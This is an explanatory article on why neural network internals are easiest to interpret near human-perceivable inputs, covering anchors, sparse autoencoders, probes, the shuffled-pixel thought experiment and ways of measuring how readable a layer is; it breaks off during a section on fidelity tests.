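# Why the internals of neural networks are easiest to read near inputs that humans can perceive

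## How people give meaning to a network's internal numbers

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and puts out another list, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how the network gets from one list to the other. Its best-known results come from networks that take in pictures or text. Networks that take in a robot's joint angles or a protein's sequence do much the same arithmetic.

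A neural network computes in layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. A unit's output is called its activation, and it changes from one input to the next. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer's activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one unit's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

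Anyone who has a network's files can inspect every activation and every weight. In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Chelsea Voss and colleagues compare this with neuroscience, where mapping which neurons connect to which is a major undertaking, and the map still wouldn't show whether a given connection excites or inhibits, or by how much. People who study artificial networks already have that information. The difficulty, as Voss and colleagues describe it, is working out what the values represent.

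### A filter with a picture and a filter without one

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, shows how early in a network the numbers become hard to interpret. It is a convolutional network, so its units are filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute the same weighted sum at each position. A photograph enters as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. In PyTorch's version, given in *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*, the first layer has 64 filters (the original had 96). Each filter covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in all three channels, so it has 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 weights.

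Each of those 363 weights belongs to one colour at one position, so a program can treat them as red, green and blue values and draw the filter as a small colour image. The image is informative because the filter multiplies its weights directly with the pixels underneath. For example, a weight of 0.1 on red in the top left corner means that more red there raises the sum. According to *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), these images show edges at various positions and angles, and opposing colours.

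A filter in the second layer covers only 5 by 5 positions, but it has 1,600 weights because it spans 64 channels, the outputs of the 64 first-layer filters. A screen can't show 64 channels as separate primary colours, but the filter can be drawn as 64 grey squares of 25 weights each. The squares are still hard to interpret, because a weight of 0.1 on channel 17 means only that more of channel 17 raises the sum, and the reader doesn't yet know what channel 17 responds to. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in the university lecture *Interpretability*, show the higher-layer filters of a small network and remark that they are "not that interesting". Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, explain that colour can represent the weights of AlexNet's first layer because its channels are those of the image, but that the channels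 lose this meaning in the hidden layers. They add that reading hidden-layer weights directly can also mislead because non-linear functions such as ReLU sit between the layers.

A second-layer weight can be interpreted by looking at the first-layer filter that produces its input. If the filter behind channel 17 looks like a vertical edge when displayed as a picture, then the weight on that channel concerns vertical edges. Third-layer weights are harder to interpret because the layer's 192 input channels are themselves mixtures of 64 others, and none of them has a picture.

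In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Chris Olah and colleagues observed that much of the recent work dealt with a network's input and output layers, arguably because those layers have clear meanings. In an image classifier, the input values are colours at pixels, and the output values are the probabilities of named classes. Three years later, Voss and colleagues still found it quite uncommon to look at weights beyond the first layer, and they named three barriers to doing so.

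A weight connects two units, and it means nothing to a person who does not know what both units represent. Voss and colleagues compare interpreting weights to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has to make up names for the values in the machine's registers. They get their names from feature visualization, which generates an image that a given unit responds to strongly. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that these images can also be hard to interpret, in which case the problem has only moved from the weights to the features. The objection is fair, but it matters less when an image plainly shows something the analyst can name, such as a floppy ear, than when it shows a tangle of texture that tells the analyst little.

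Indirect interactions also make a network's weights hard to interpret. Interacting units are often several layers apart, with no single weight connecting them. Multiplying the weights along the path between them gives a combined figure, but this figure is misleading where the non-linear functions strongly affect the result.

The last barrier is size. AlexNet, a small network by present standards, has 61,100,840 parameters by PyTorch's count. Researchers usually study the largest weights and set aside the many small ones, though Voss and colleagues admit that they do not know how much the small ones would explain. The largest weights can also mislead, because some are noise, a by-product of fitting many connections into a small space. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes an attempt to write out every direct connection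 in a one-layer language model as a separate weight, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" was noise of this kind. It favoured "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

### Anchors

The researchers could recognise that weight as suspect because it connected two pieces of text, "IN" and "utions". They could see that the pairing was odd and count how often it occurred. If the weight had connected unit 212 to unit 87, they could not have recognised it as suspect from its size alone.

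An anchor is a place in a network where the values already mean something to people, usually the input or the output. Olah (2022) explains the reasoning behind this idea, without using the word "anchor", in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A weight has a meaning only if the activations at both its ends have one, just as the line of code y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. In a few special designs, an analyst can avoid interpreting the hidden values by describing every operation in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. Olah explains that this works "since we generally understand the inputs and outputs". For most networks, the analyst has to break the hidden activations into pieces and find a meaning for each.

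Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, likewise describes inputs and outputs as "inherently interpretable (hopefully!)". Olah's "generally" and Nanda's "hopefully" are the same hedge. It matters very little for images and text, from which both authors draw their examples, but it might matter a good deal for a network whose input is a list of forty joint angles and motor currents.

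### Features, probes and interventions

Most tools in use today start from an anchor and work inwards, usually assigning meanings to features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that researchers take to stand for one thing. If a layer has 512 units, its activations for one input are a point in a 512-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in this space, defined by a fixed mixture of units, and its strength is how far the point lies along that direction.

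Researchers began by interpreting single units, which would be simpler, but moved away from this approach because many units respond to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units and so has to store them along overlapping directions.

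The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding those directions without a prior list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

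Here x is the list of activations, c is the list of strengths that the autoencoder assigns to the features in its dictionary, and x̂ is the copy of x that it rebuilds from them. The first term is the squared error of the copy, and the second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by α. If the loss had only the first term, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features at once, and no feature would have to stand for anything in particular. The second term discourages this, but on its own it could be minimized by setting every strength to zero. In the small language model Pythia-70M, x has 512 numbers, so a dictionary of twice that width has 1,024 features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a known side effect of the penalty, which is that the autoencoder can lower its loss by shrinking the strengths a little, even though this makes the copy less accurate. Some later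 designs fix the number of active features instead of penalizing their strengths.

The result is a dictionary of unlabeled directions in arbitrary order. A low training loss does not make them interpretable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and no objective of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Someone still has to name the entries. To name entry 556, Cunningham and colleagues collected the tokens that activated it, which were mostly apostrophes. To check the name, they removed the feature from the running model and looked at the predictions. The token whose score fell most was "s", as expected for a feature that detects the apostrophe in "let's". Anyone who reads English can understand both the input tokens used to name the feature and the output tokens used to check it.

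Probing starts with a concept, such as whether a passage is in German. A researcher collects passages in German and other languages, labels them, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the labels from a layer's activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the language, though the network may not use it. Labels for German text are easy to produce because a person can recognize the language by looking at a passage.

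Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses a feature. They change some activations while the network runs and observe the effect on later activations and the output. Removing a feature or a unit is called ablation, and pushing the activations along a feature is called steering. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which switching off a single unit that responds to snow cut the accuracy for "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off twenty units that seemed to correspond to trees removed more than half of the tree pixels. If people couldn't recognise the output, an intervention would still show that some numbers change others, but the researcher couldn't say what the change meant.

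Researchers again disagree about whether the field was right to give up on single neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAE features do. By contrast, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to predict almost as well as before. The number was about twenty times as high for the largest Gemma 3 model as for the smallest. The disagreement is about which parts of a network to name, and researchers need anchors to name them in either case.

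Some of the new evidence for neurons comes from looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the prediction. An automated description that relied on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

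### Anchors that nobody sees

The anchors so far have been pictures or text, but a definition can also serve as an anchor. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018) is about a network that scores how a small molecule sits against a protein. Its input is a three-dimensional grid with 35 channels, one for each type of atom, and each of its 32 first-layer filters has 35 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 945 weights. Nobody has ever looked at a 35-channel density of atoms, yet the first-layer weights can be interpreted because each channel had a meaning before training began. As in AlexNet, only the first layer's weights can be read this way, though the channels here get their meaning from chemistry rather than colour vision. Joint angles are also defined in advance, so 30 degrees at the left knee has a clear meaning.

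It is uncertain how far into a network such definitions reach. A person who sees a hundred image patches that activate a unit can often say at once what they share, but a person given a hundred lists of joint angles may have no idea what the lists have in common, even knowing what each number means. The usual notion of a feature also depends on people. Olah notes that defining a feature as a "meaningful, articulable property of the input" excludes any feature that humans do not understand. A layer that looks unreadable may therefore have no orderly structure, or it may have structure that nobody is in a position to recognise, so it is unclear whether readability depends on the network or on how people relate to its inputs.

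## What makes an input space perceivable to humans

A network's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive, each a list of numbers or symbols. The space is perceivable if people can take in those inputs by looking, listening or reading, with only a screen or loudspeaker to present them.

An input space is perceivable to humans if it meets two conditions. First, the display must be plain, meaning that a fixed rule turns each number or symbol into a spot of light, a movement of the loudspeaker or a piece of writing, without calculating anything from many of them together. Second, someone who is given a handful of typical inputs must be able to notice what they have in common without first learning what each number stands for. The inputs must be typical because most points in a pixel space are static that no camera would produce. The activity of 20,000 genes meets the first condition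 but not the second. A screen can display it as a grid of grey squares, but people who see the squares still have no idea what makes one tissue sample different from another.

Whether an input is perceivable depends on who is perceiving it. Heat maps, a common kind of explanation, colour the parts of a photograph that most affected a network's output. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) points out that they are useless to blind people, who are the main users of some apps that describe photographs. After searching four publication venues and adding works from elsewhere, Choudhury found only ten works on making explanations of AI accessible. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarises a similar argument by Zhou and Danks, who hold that a model is interpretable only for a specific audience, such as engineers or users.

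### Four kinds of input

For sighted, hearing adults who can read, inputs fall into four kinds. Pictures, sound and text are perceivable, and the rest are not.

| Kind of input | Examples | What a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived directly | Pixels, audio | A screen or loudspeaker |
| Read | Text | A screen and knowledge of the language |
| Renderable | Joint angles, protein sequences | A program that builds a picture, animation or sound |
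| Known through labels or theory | Gene-expression vectors, chemical fingerprints | Names for the numbers, or facts about where the input came from |

People recognise a dog in a photograph or a slamming door in a recording without being taught the format. They also notice more than they can put into words. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the shimmering column of light where the sun hits rippling water, which looks familiar but has no good name. The image network in that article also has several detectors for floppy ears that respond to slightly different lengths and degrees of droopiness, and a written label would hide these differences. The article therefore recommends images over written labels for representing what an image network has learned, and suggests audio clips for an audio network.

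Reading takes years of schooling, and people can perceive text only in languages they know. Someone who reads only English will not be able to tell what fifty Finnish sentences that activate a feature have in common. But people can perceive language through more than one sense. As Choudhury notes, they can see it as print, hear it as speech or feel it as braille.

People can perceive a robot's joint angles once a program draws the robot in that posture, and a protein's sequence once software finds or predicts its three-dimensional shape. The program has to supply information that the input lacks, such as the lengths of the robot's limbs or the way the protein folds. It may also leave information out. An animation of an arm shows the joint angles but not the motor currents, so someone who only watches the animation would misread a unit that responds to current. A rendering is good enough if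 it keeps the information the network has learned to use, but the researcher may not know yet what that is. Data can also be rendered as sound. *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that this technique, called sonification, has great potential for explaining systems whose data is not audio.

A gene-expression vector lists how active each gene was in a sample. A biologist can plot it as coloured squares, but their order is arbitrary, and the biologist can learn something from them only with labels such as the gene names or the tissue the sample came from. A chemical fingerprint is typically a list of zeros and ones that record which fragments a molecule contains. Chemists can't reliably draw a molecule from its fingerprint alone, since different molecules can have the same fingerprint.

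Whether an input space counts as perceivable depends on what the network takes in, which may differ from what the task is about. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, studied music classifiers whose input is 57 measurements of each three-second clip, rather than the sound itself. The measurements include tempo and spectral centroid, the point around which the sound's frequencies are centred. To give hidden units a meaning, Das and Hitzler first turned the measurements into tags. A clip in the top quarter for spectral centroid got the tag "bright", and one in the bottom quarter got "dark". A program then searched for combinations of tags that fitted the clips on which a unit was strongly active. Das and Hitzler describe the tags as stand-ins for relative acoustic behaviour, not exact measurements of what people hear. A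 researcher who had kept the clips could play them, but could not play the measurements alone.

### Small, familiar and expert-readable inputs

An input with few numbers can be harder to perceive than one with thousands. People recognise a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels at once, although it contains 3,072 numbers. A robot arm may have only seven joint angles, but people have to work out its posture from them one joint at a time.

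Familiarity is also a poor guide to whether humans can perceive an input space. Shoppers see barcodes every day but can't tell milk from batteries by the stripes. People who have never seen a microscope image of an unusual crystal can still sort fifty such images by shape.

Whether an input space is perceivable can depend on a person's expertise. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time running across, frequency running up and brightness showing intensity. Experts can find spectrograms familiar while laypeople struggle with them, according to *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023). *Listen to Interpret* (2022) notes that an alarm highlighted in a spectrogram means much less to a person than the sound of the alarm. With enough practice, a phonetician might learn to read spectrograms almost as other people read print,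 and spectrograms would then be perceivable to that phonetician.

Much expert knowledge is narrower than this. A doctor who remembers the normal range for potassium knows that a level of 7 millimoles per litre is dangerous. But that knowledge concerns one number, and it doesn't let the doctor glance at the full blood results of forty patients and notice what they have in common.

### Hard cases

A voice recording is a list of air-pressure values, often 16,000 or more for each second. Plotted, the words "seven" and "nine" are two jagged bands that most people couldn't tell apart, but anyone who knows English can distinguish them by ear. Audio counts as perceivable because people can understand it in one simple form, sound, even though they can't read it from a plot. In a user study, *AudioMNIST* (2018) found that explanations of networks trained on spoken digits were easier to interpret as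 sound than as images. The choice of image also matters. In a speech example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), switching a network's input from waveforms to spectrograms made its decisions easier to interpret, and accuracy rose from 91.74 to 95.87 percent.

**Text as integers.** Language models receive text as integers. GPT-2, for example, receives "Hello world" as 15496 and 995. People can't read these numbers directly, but a fixed table maps each one to a piece of text, much as a font maps each character code to a shape. Displaying text already involves such lookups, so the input is still perceivable.

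**Compressed audio codes.** Some audio models take in codes from a neural codec, a network trained to compress sound. The codec describes each short slice of sound with a few integers, which resemble a language model's tokens. A single code has no fixed sound, because a trained decoder computes the sound from many codes together. The codes are therefore renderable but not perceivable. People can still listen to the clips that activate a unit, but a weight on one particular code is harder to interpret because that code can't be played by itself.

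**Infrared and radar.** Infrared cameras record light that human eyes can't detect. Their images are perceivable because a screen can show each reading as a shade of grey at its own place in the scene, and people recognise a warm body against a cold wall. The raw echoes from imaging radar are renderable, since a computer has to combine many of them to form a picture. If a network takes in the finished pictures instead, its input is perceivable, though untrained viewers can misread it, for instance because tall buildings seem to lean towards the sensor.

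SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as text. For example, ethanol is CCO and dimethyl ether is COC. A chemist immediately recognizes the first as the alcohol in drinks and the second as a gas, while most other people see the same three letters in a different order. Longer strings use digits to mark where rings close, and the two atoms that a digit joins may be far apart in the string, so chemists generally prefer a drawing. Short strings are therefore text for a chemist and long ones are renderable, while for everyone else all of them are renderable at best.

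**Proprioception.** People can touch their noses with their eyes shut because they sense the positions of their own limbs. They can't sense a robot's joint angles this way, because the sense relies on receptors in their own muscles, tendons and joints, and no screen or loudspeaker can feed the robot's angles into those receptors. The robot's state is still renderable as an animation, and having a body probably helps people understand the animation, more so for a humanlike arm than for a six-legged machine.

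### A classifier trained on shuffled pixels

Applying the same random rearrangement of pixels to every photograph in a collection preserves their information but makes them look much like white noise to people, as *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) notes. Training one network on the originals and another on the shuffled versions separates what a network can learn from what a person can see.

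The networks have to be fully connected, meaning that every first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel and nothing in the design marks two pixels as neighbours. For example, an image might have four pixels, with 0.9 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.8 and 0.2 in the bottom row. A unit with weights 1 and −1 in each row responds to a bright left side, and its sum is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. If we swap the two bottom pixels and the unit's two bottom weights, the sum is still 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4, but the weights, viewed as a picture, change from a vertical edge to a checkerboard.

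The same holds for images of any size. If x is the list of pixels, P is the shuffle and W₁ is the table of first-layer weights, then

$$(W_1P^{-1})(Px) = W_1x$$

The left side describes a network that takes in shuffled pixels and has its first-layer weights rearranged to match. Its first layer computes the same sums as the ordinary network on the right, so if the later weights are the same, every later activation is the same.

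So far, this means only that a matching network exists. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proved that training preserves the match. In basic gradient descent, a first-layer weight changes in proportion to its pixel's value times an error signal at the unit. If the two networks start out matched, their error signals are equal and each pixel's value has moved together with its weight, so corresponding weights change by the same amount. The networks therefore still match after one step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. The result also holds for Adam, a widely used training method that adjusts each weight according to a record of its past gradients, because this record moves with the weight.

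In practice, the starting weights are random, so nobody rearranges them to match the shuffle. The proof therefore requires the initial first-layer weights to be drawn independently from the same distribution, which makes any rearrangement of them as likely as the original. Training on shuffled images then produces the same functions, up to the shuffle, with the same probabilities as training on the originals, though two individual runs can differ. The argument fails if the network or its training treats neighbouring pixels specially, as convolution does, or if the training crops or mirrors the images after the shuffle.

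Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran the comparison with the Adam optimizer and without cropping or mirroring. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the fully connected network reached 59.3 percent accuracy with both ordinary and shuffled pixels. Accuracy on individual classes differed by up to 6.9 percentage points, for birds, which may only reflect different random starts. A convolutional network's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 57.3 percent when the pixels were shuffled, because its small filters cover neighbouring pixels and the shuffle had scattered them.

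The first-layer filters of the fully connected network trained on shuffled pixels look like specks when drawn as images. Moving each weight back to its pixel's original place restores whatever shapes an ordinary network's filters would have had, although these can be fairly noisy in fully connected networks. In a matched pair of networks, the hidden activations are identical, so a probe for ships would do equally well on both, and a sparse autoencoder trained in the same way would find the same features. The difference appears only when a person looks at a filter or at the inputs that activate a unit, so readability must depend partly on the viewer.

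The thought experiment doesn't test how depth affects interpretability. The shuffle rearranges only the first-layer weights, so a third-layer weight is equally hard to interpret in both networks.

It is also a mild case of an unperceivable input, because the researcher knows the shuffle and can reverse it. Even an unknown shuffle is surprisingly easy to undo. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, relied on the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. They computed the correlation ρ between every two pixels i and j across a set of images, and turned it into a distance:

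$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{-\log|\rho_{ij}|}$$

Two pixels with a correlation of 0.9 are given a distance of about 0.32, and two with a correlation of 0.1 are given a distance of about 1.52. A program linked each pixel to its nearest neighbours, measured distances along these links and arranged the pixels on a plane to fit those distances. For images of 27 by 27 pixels, the typical error was about nine pixel widths when the program used 10 images and 1.2 when it used 1,000. More recently, *Self-Organizing Maps for the Reconstruction of Images in Pixel Permuted Image Stacks* (Price, Kott and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt stacks of colour images from their jumbled pixels without prior information about the originals.

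These methods succeed because there was a picture to recover. *URLOST* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to shuffled images and to data that never came from a picture. The method groups input numbers that carry information about each other and trains a network on the groups. On shuffled CIFAR-10 images, a simple classifier that used the network's learned features reached 86.4 percent accuracy. On gene-expression data from cancers, the method reached 94.9 percent, against 90.6 percent for a similar network that grouped the numbers at random. Grouping related genes helped the network, but putting them side by side on a screen still doesn't produce a picture that a person would recognise.

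## How the readability of a layer is measured

A layer is readable if people can tell what its units or features respond to. Researchers score this in several ways, most of which test a judge, either a person or a program standing in for one.

### Choosing between two images

For several years, the usual test for image networks was a choice between two pictures. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, plus two new images, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant has to pick the new image that activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct choices, so random guessing would average 50 percent.

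In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to find out whether scale makes networks easier to read. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. Neither more parameters nor more training images helped. With photographs as examples, people scored around 80 percent on all nine networks, and none was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

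Even the 80 percent score came from an easy test, because the new images were from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and scores fell sharply. When the examples were computer-generated images instead of photographs, people did little better than guessing.

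People can also answer the test correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones that activate the unit moderately, which tell people almost nothing about it. Participants still scored 60.0 percent on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, the scores were 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Measured by the gain over these new baselines, the ranking reverses, with about 26 points for ViT-B/32 and 23 for ResNet-50.

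Colin and colleagues therefore use two other tasks. In one, people see what activates a feature and then click on the part of a new image where they expect the feature to be active. A click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5 however much of the image the feature covers, so all networks have the same baseline. In the other task, people describe the feature in their own words, and a program measures how well the descriptions fit the images and each other. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Of the six networks in the study, DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings and the lowest click score.

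### Replacing the participants with a program

Tests on people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-image choice with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and that its makers tuned to agree with people. If f(q, e) is the similarity of a new image q to an example e, then the average similarity of q to a set E of K examples is

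$$s(q,E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q,e)$$

The next step is to compute how much closer q is to the strongly activating examples E⁺ than to the weakly activating ones E⁻:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

The probability of a correct choice between the strongly activating new image q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻ is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and α controls how strongly p responds to a difference in similarity. If Δ is the same for both new images, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

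The scores correlated with the human responses from 2023 at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 across units. The team then used the program to pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring untested units in two networks. In a new experiment, 236 people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

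The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Using human participants would have cost about a billion dollars, according to the study's web page. More accurate networks tended to have less readable units.

DreamSim works because people have impressions of how similar two images look, and a program can learn to copy them, though it has to copy them well. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* describes a 2023 attempt that used an older similarity measure, which matched people's judgments well only in a network's early layers. People have no such impressions of how similar two lists of motor currents are, so a program has nothing to copy.

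### Describing a feature and predicting its activity

For text, the judge is usually another language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out its steps. One model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description, such as "food". A second model, the simulator, reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of a set of test passages. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions â over all tokens t:

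$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Suppose the activations on the four words "she ate fruit today" are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 6 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2, and their correlation r is 32/√(48 × 24), or about 0.94. Doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged, so the simulator needs to match only the pattern of the activations, not their scale.

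Test passages are hard to choose because most features are inactive on most text. Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on only 640 tokens, and a random sample of that size would rarely contain a strong activation, so they mixed random passages with strongly activating ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that this mixture makes the correlation too high for broad descriptions, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes an even easier test, in which the simulator predicted activations on the same passages that the description was based on.

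Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so evaluations now often use yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge reads a description and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, of these quicker tests, fuzzing agrees best with the simulator's score. SAEBench, a common benchmark for sparse autoencoders, reports the share of a judge's answers that are correct (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

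A judge can do well on such tests without a good description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined stored fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2. Language models had reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.838. But the software that built the tests had put an average of 3.6 marks on inactive examples and 1.9 on active ones. A rule that ignored the description and only counted marks reached 0.969 when given the number of marks on inactive examples. Chen did not show that published rankings are wrong, but a score of 0.84 on these tests is weak evidence that a description is good.

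Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measure how interpretable a feature is without using a description of it. A judge sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and picks the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and averaged 65 percent accuracy. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 also did the task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

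A feature can pass all these tests and still fail to activate on many inputs that fit its description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features with SAEBench-style scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages.

### Matching features to a catalogue

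Few people can judge a protein sequence by reading it, so researchers compare features of protein networks with a database. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each link in the chain is a residue. Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain by hand, records which residues belong to binding sites and other known parts. Let TP be the number of residues where the feature is active and the label applies, FP the number where only the feature is active, and FN the number where only the label applies. Then

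$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

For example, a feature might be active on 10 of 1,000 residues, 6 of them in a binding site of 12 residues. Its precision is 6/10 = 0.6, its recall is 6/12 = 0.5, and its F1 is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Plain accuracy would be useless here because the feature agrees with the label on 99 percent of residues, but a feature that was never active would agree on 98.8 percent.

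Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this kind of weakness on image and language networks. They removed half of a concept's correct labels, or added as many false ones as there were correct ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed, among them F1 and correlation. The rest failed mostly because they handle rare concepts badly. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they use the concept to predict the activation instead of the reverse.)

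The result also depends on how recall is counted. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found a feature that is active on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain they tested. These domains are hundreds of residues long, so the feature's recall was only 0.011, although its precision was perfect. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain, and a domain counts as found if the feature is active on at least one of its residues. This raised the feature's recall to 1.0 and its F1 from about 0.02 to 1. In the example above, the same rule would raise F1 from 0.55 to 0.75. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows this rule, while *ProtSAE* (2025) uses ordinary recall, so F1 scores can differ between protein papers even for identical features.

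Some researchers look for features that overlap with a label more often than chance would predict. When the feature and the label are rare, this is a much weaker requirement than a high F1. If only 2 of the example feature's 10 active residues were in the binding site, its F1 would be 0.18, and the feature would be a poor guide to binding sites. But chance alone would put only 10 × 12/1,000 = 0.12 active residues there on average, and the probability of two or more is about 0.006, which most researchers would call significant. If there were a thousand times as many residues in the same proportions, F1 would still be 0.18, but the probability would be practically zero. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) therefore combines a significance test with separate minimums for the strength of the association and for how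 often the feature is active.

As a safeguard, *RumiFold* (2026) labels a feature with a concept only if the feature predicts that concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size does. The database limits this method too, because a correct activation counts as an error if nobody has recorded the label yet.

Language models can also describe protein features, but they rely on the same database. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the database's information about each protein, both when it described a feature and when it predicted how active that feature would be on new proteins. The median correlation between its predictions and the actual activity was 0.72. This shows that the features are related to known facts about proteins, but not that Claude could have recognised the patterns from the sequences alone.

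### Running the network on reconstructed activations

Fidelity tests measure how much of a layer's activity a sparse autoencoder captures. The simplest compares the activations x with the autoencoder's copy x̂:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

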